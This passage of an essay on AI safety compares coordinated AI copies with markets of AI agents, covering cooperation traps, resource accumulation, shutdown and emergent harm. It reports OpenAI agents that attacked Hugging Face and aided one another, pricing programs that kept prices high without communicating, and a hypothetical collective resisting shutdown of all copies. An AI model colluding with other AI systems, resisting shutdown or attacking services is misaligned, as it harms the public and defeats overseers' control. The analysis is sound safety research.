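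A market can avoid it too, if it has the right rules at the right time. Suppose restaurants charge for unused tables. While everyone is still making single requests, a charge of 7% of what a table is worth to a party is enough to make double requests unprofitable. Once everyone is making double requests, the charge must exceed 92% for any one system to gain by stopping. At charges between 7% and 92%, both arrangements are stable, and the market's history determines which one it ends up with. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society selects good arrangements over bad ones, and they warn that escaping a bad one may be difficult or impossible.

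Genewein and colleagues object that, in principle, maximising the Legg-Hutter measure wouldn't produce a solipsistic superintelligence. The environments in the measure include ones that keep changing and ones that require cooperation. They accept that, in practice, building a cooperative superintelligence would take more careful training and testing than today's mostly static benchmarks provide. (Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind is a co-author of both papers.)

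The objection shows that intelligence in the Legg-Hutter sense doesn't exclude cooperation. It is a weaker answer to the criticism of how developers actually train AI. A system that is able to cooperate may also have no reason to. A booking system that predicted its rivals perfectly would still make double requests if nobody charged for unused tables, because that is better for its own users whatever the rivals do. AIXI has the further problem that it can't consider a world containing another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Recent work extends the theory to deal with this.

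The evidence from language models is mixed. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which models playing repeated games never cooperated again with a partner that had defected. But many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face helped one another to their own detriment, perhaps because they had earlier been trained to collaborate. If so, developers can train systems to cooperate within a group, but this doesn't ensure that the group will cooperate with anyone outside it.

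### Which of the four assumptions hold for a group?

The two forms of organisation differ most in whether the group as a whole has a goal.

| Assumption | Coordinated copies | Market of specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | One goal for the whole group | No overall goal; members supply what buyers pay for |
| Long planning | As far ahead as the central planner looks | Members may plan far ahead, but nobody plans for the whole |
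| Rapid learning | What one copy learns, all can learn | Fast, but members have reasons to keep discoveries secret |
| Acquiring resources | The group acquires what its goal requires | Members that reinvest outgrow the others |

Systems that accumulate resources can grow to make up most of a market, even if they are rare at first. Suppose that 100 systems each start with one unit of capacity, and that one of them reinvests everything and doubles its capacity each year while the other 99 stay the same size. After ten years, that system has 1,024 units, or 91% of the total. The standard argument for instrumental convergence relies on agents working out that resources are useful, but here competition produces a similar result without that reasoning. Genewein and colleagues mention a related argument that competition between states favours those that adopt technologies that increase their power.

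The prediction about shutdown changes more. A copy in a coordinated collective might let an operator switch it off without protest, because the other copies will carry on and a backup can replace it. Testing whether one copy resists shutdown would reveal little about the group, which might still work hard to stop anyone switching off all the copies at once. In a market, if a regulator closes one AI delivery-planning service, its customers can move to a rival the same day. The market as a whole may be very hard to shut down even if no system resists, because so many people depend on it.

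A coordinated collective with the wrong goal could pursue it deliberately, much as a single misaligned agent would, whereas a market of AI agents is more likely to cause harm that no member intended. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without communicating with one another. Tomašev and colleagues add that responsibility is hard to trace when many agents contribute to an outcome. They propose keeping markets of AI agents separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and having people check what the agents produce before it takes effect.

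Real arrangements may well mix the two forms, as human economies do when companies with their own plans compete in a market that nobody plans. A market could also turn into something more like a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues think a network could gain general intelligence suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, a system that assigns tasks to the others. If most members took their assignments from the same orchestrator, the network could also acquire a single goal without the members themselves changing. The researchers suggest looking for lasting clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information as one warning sign.
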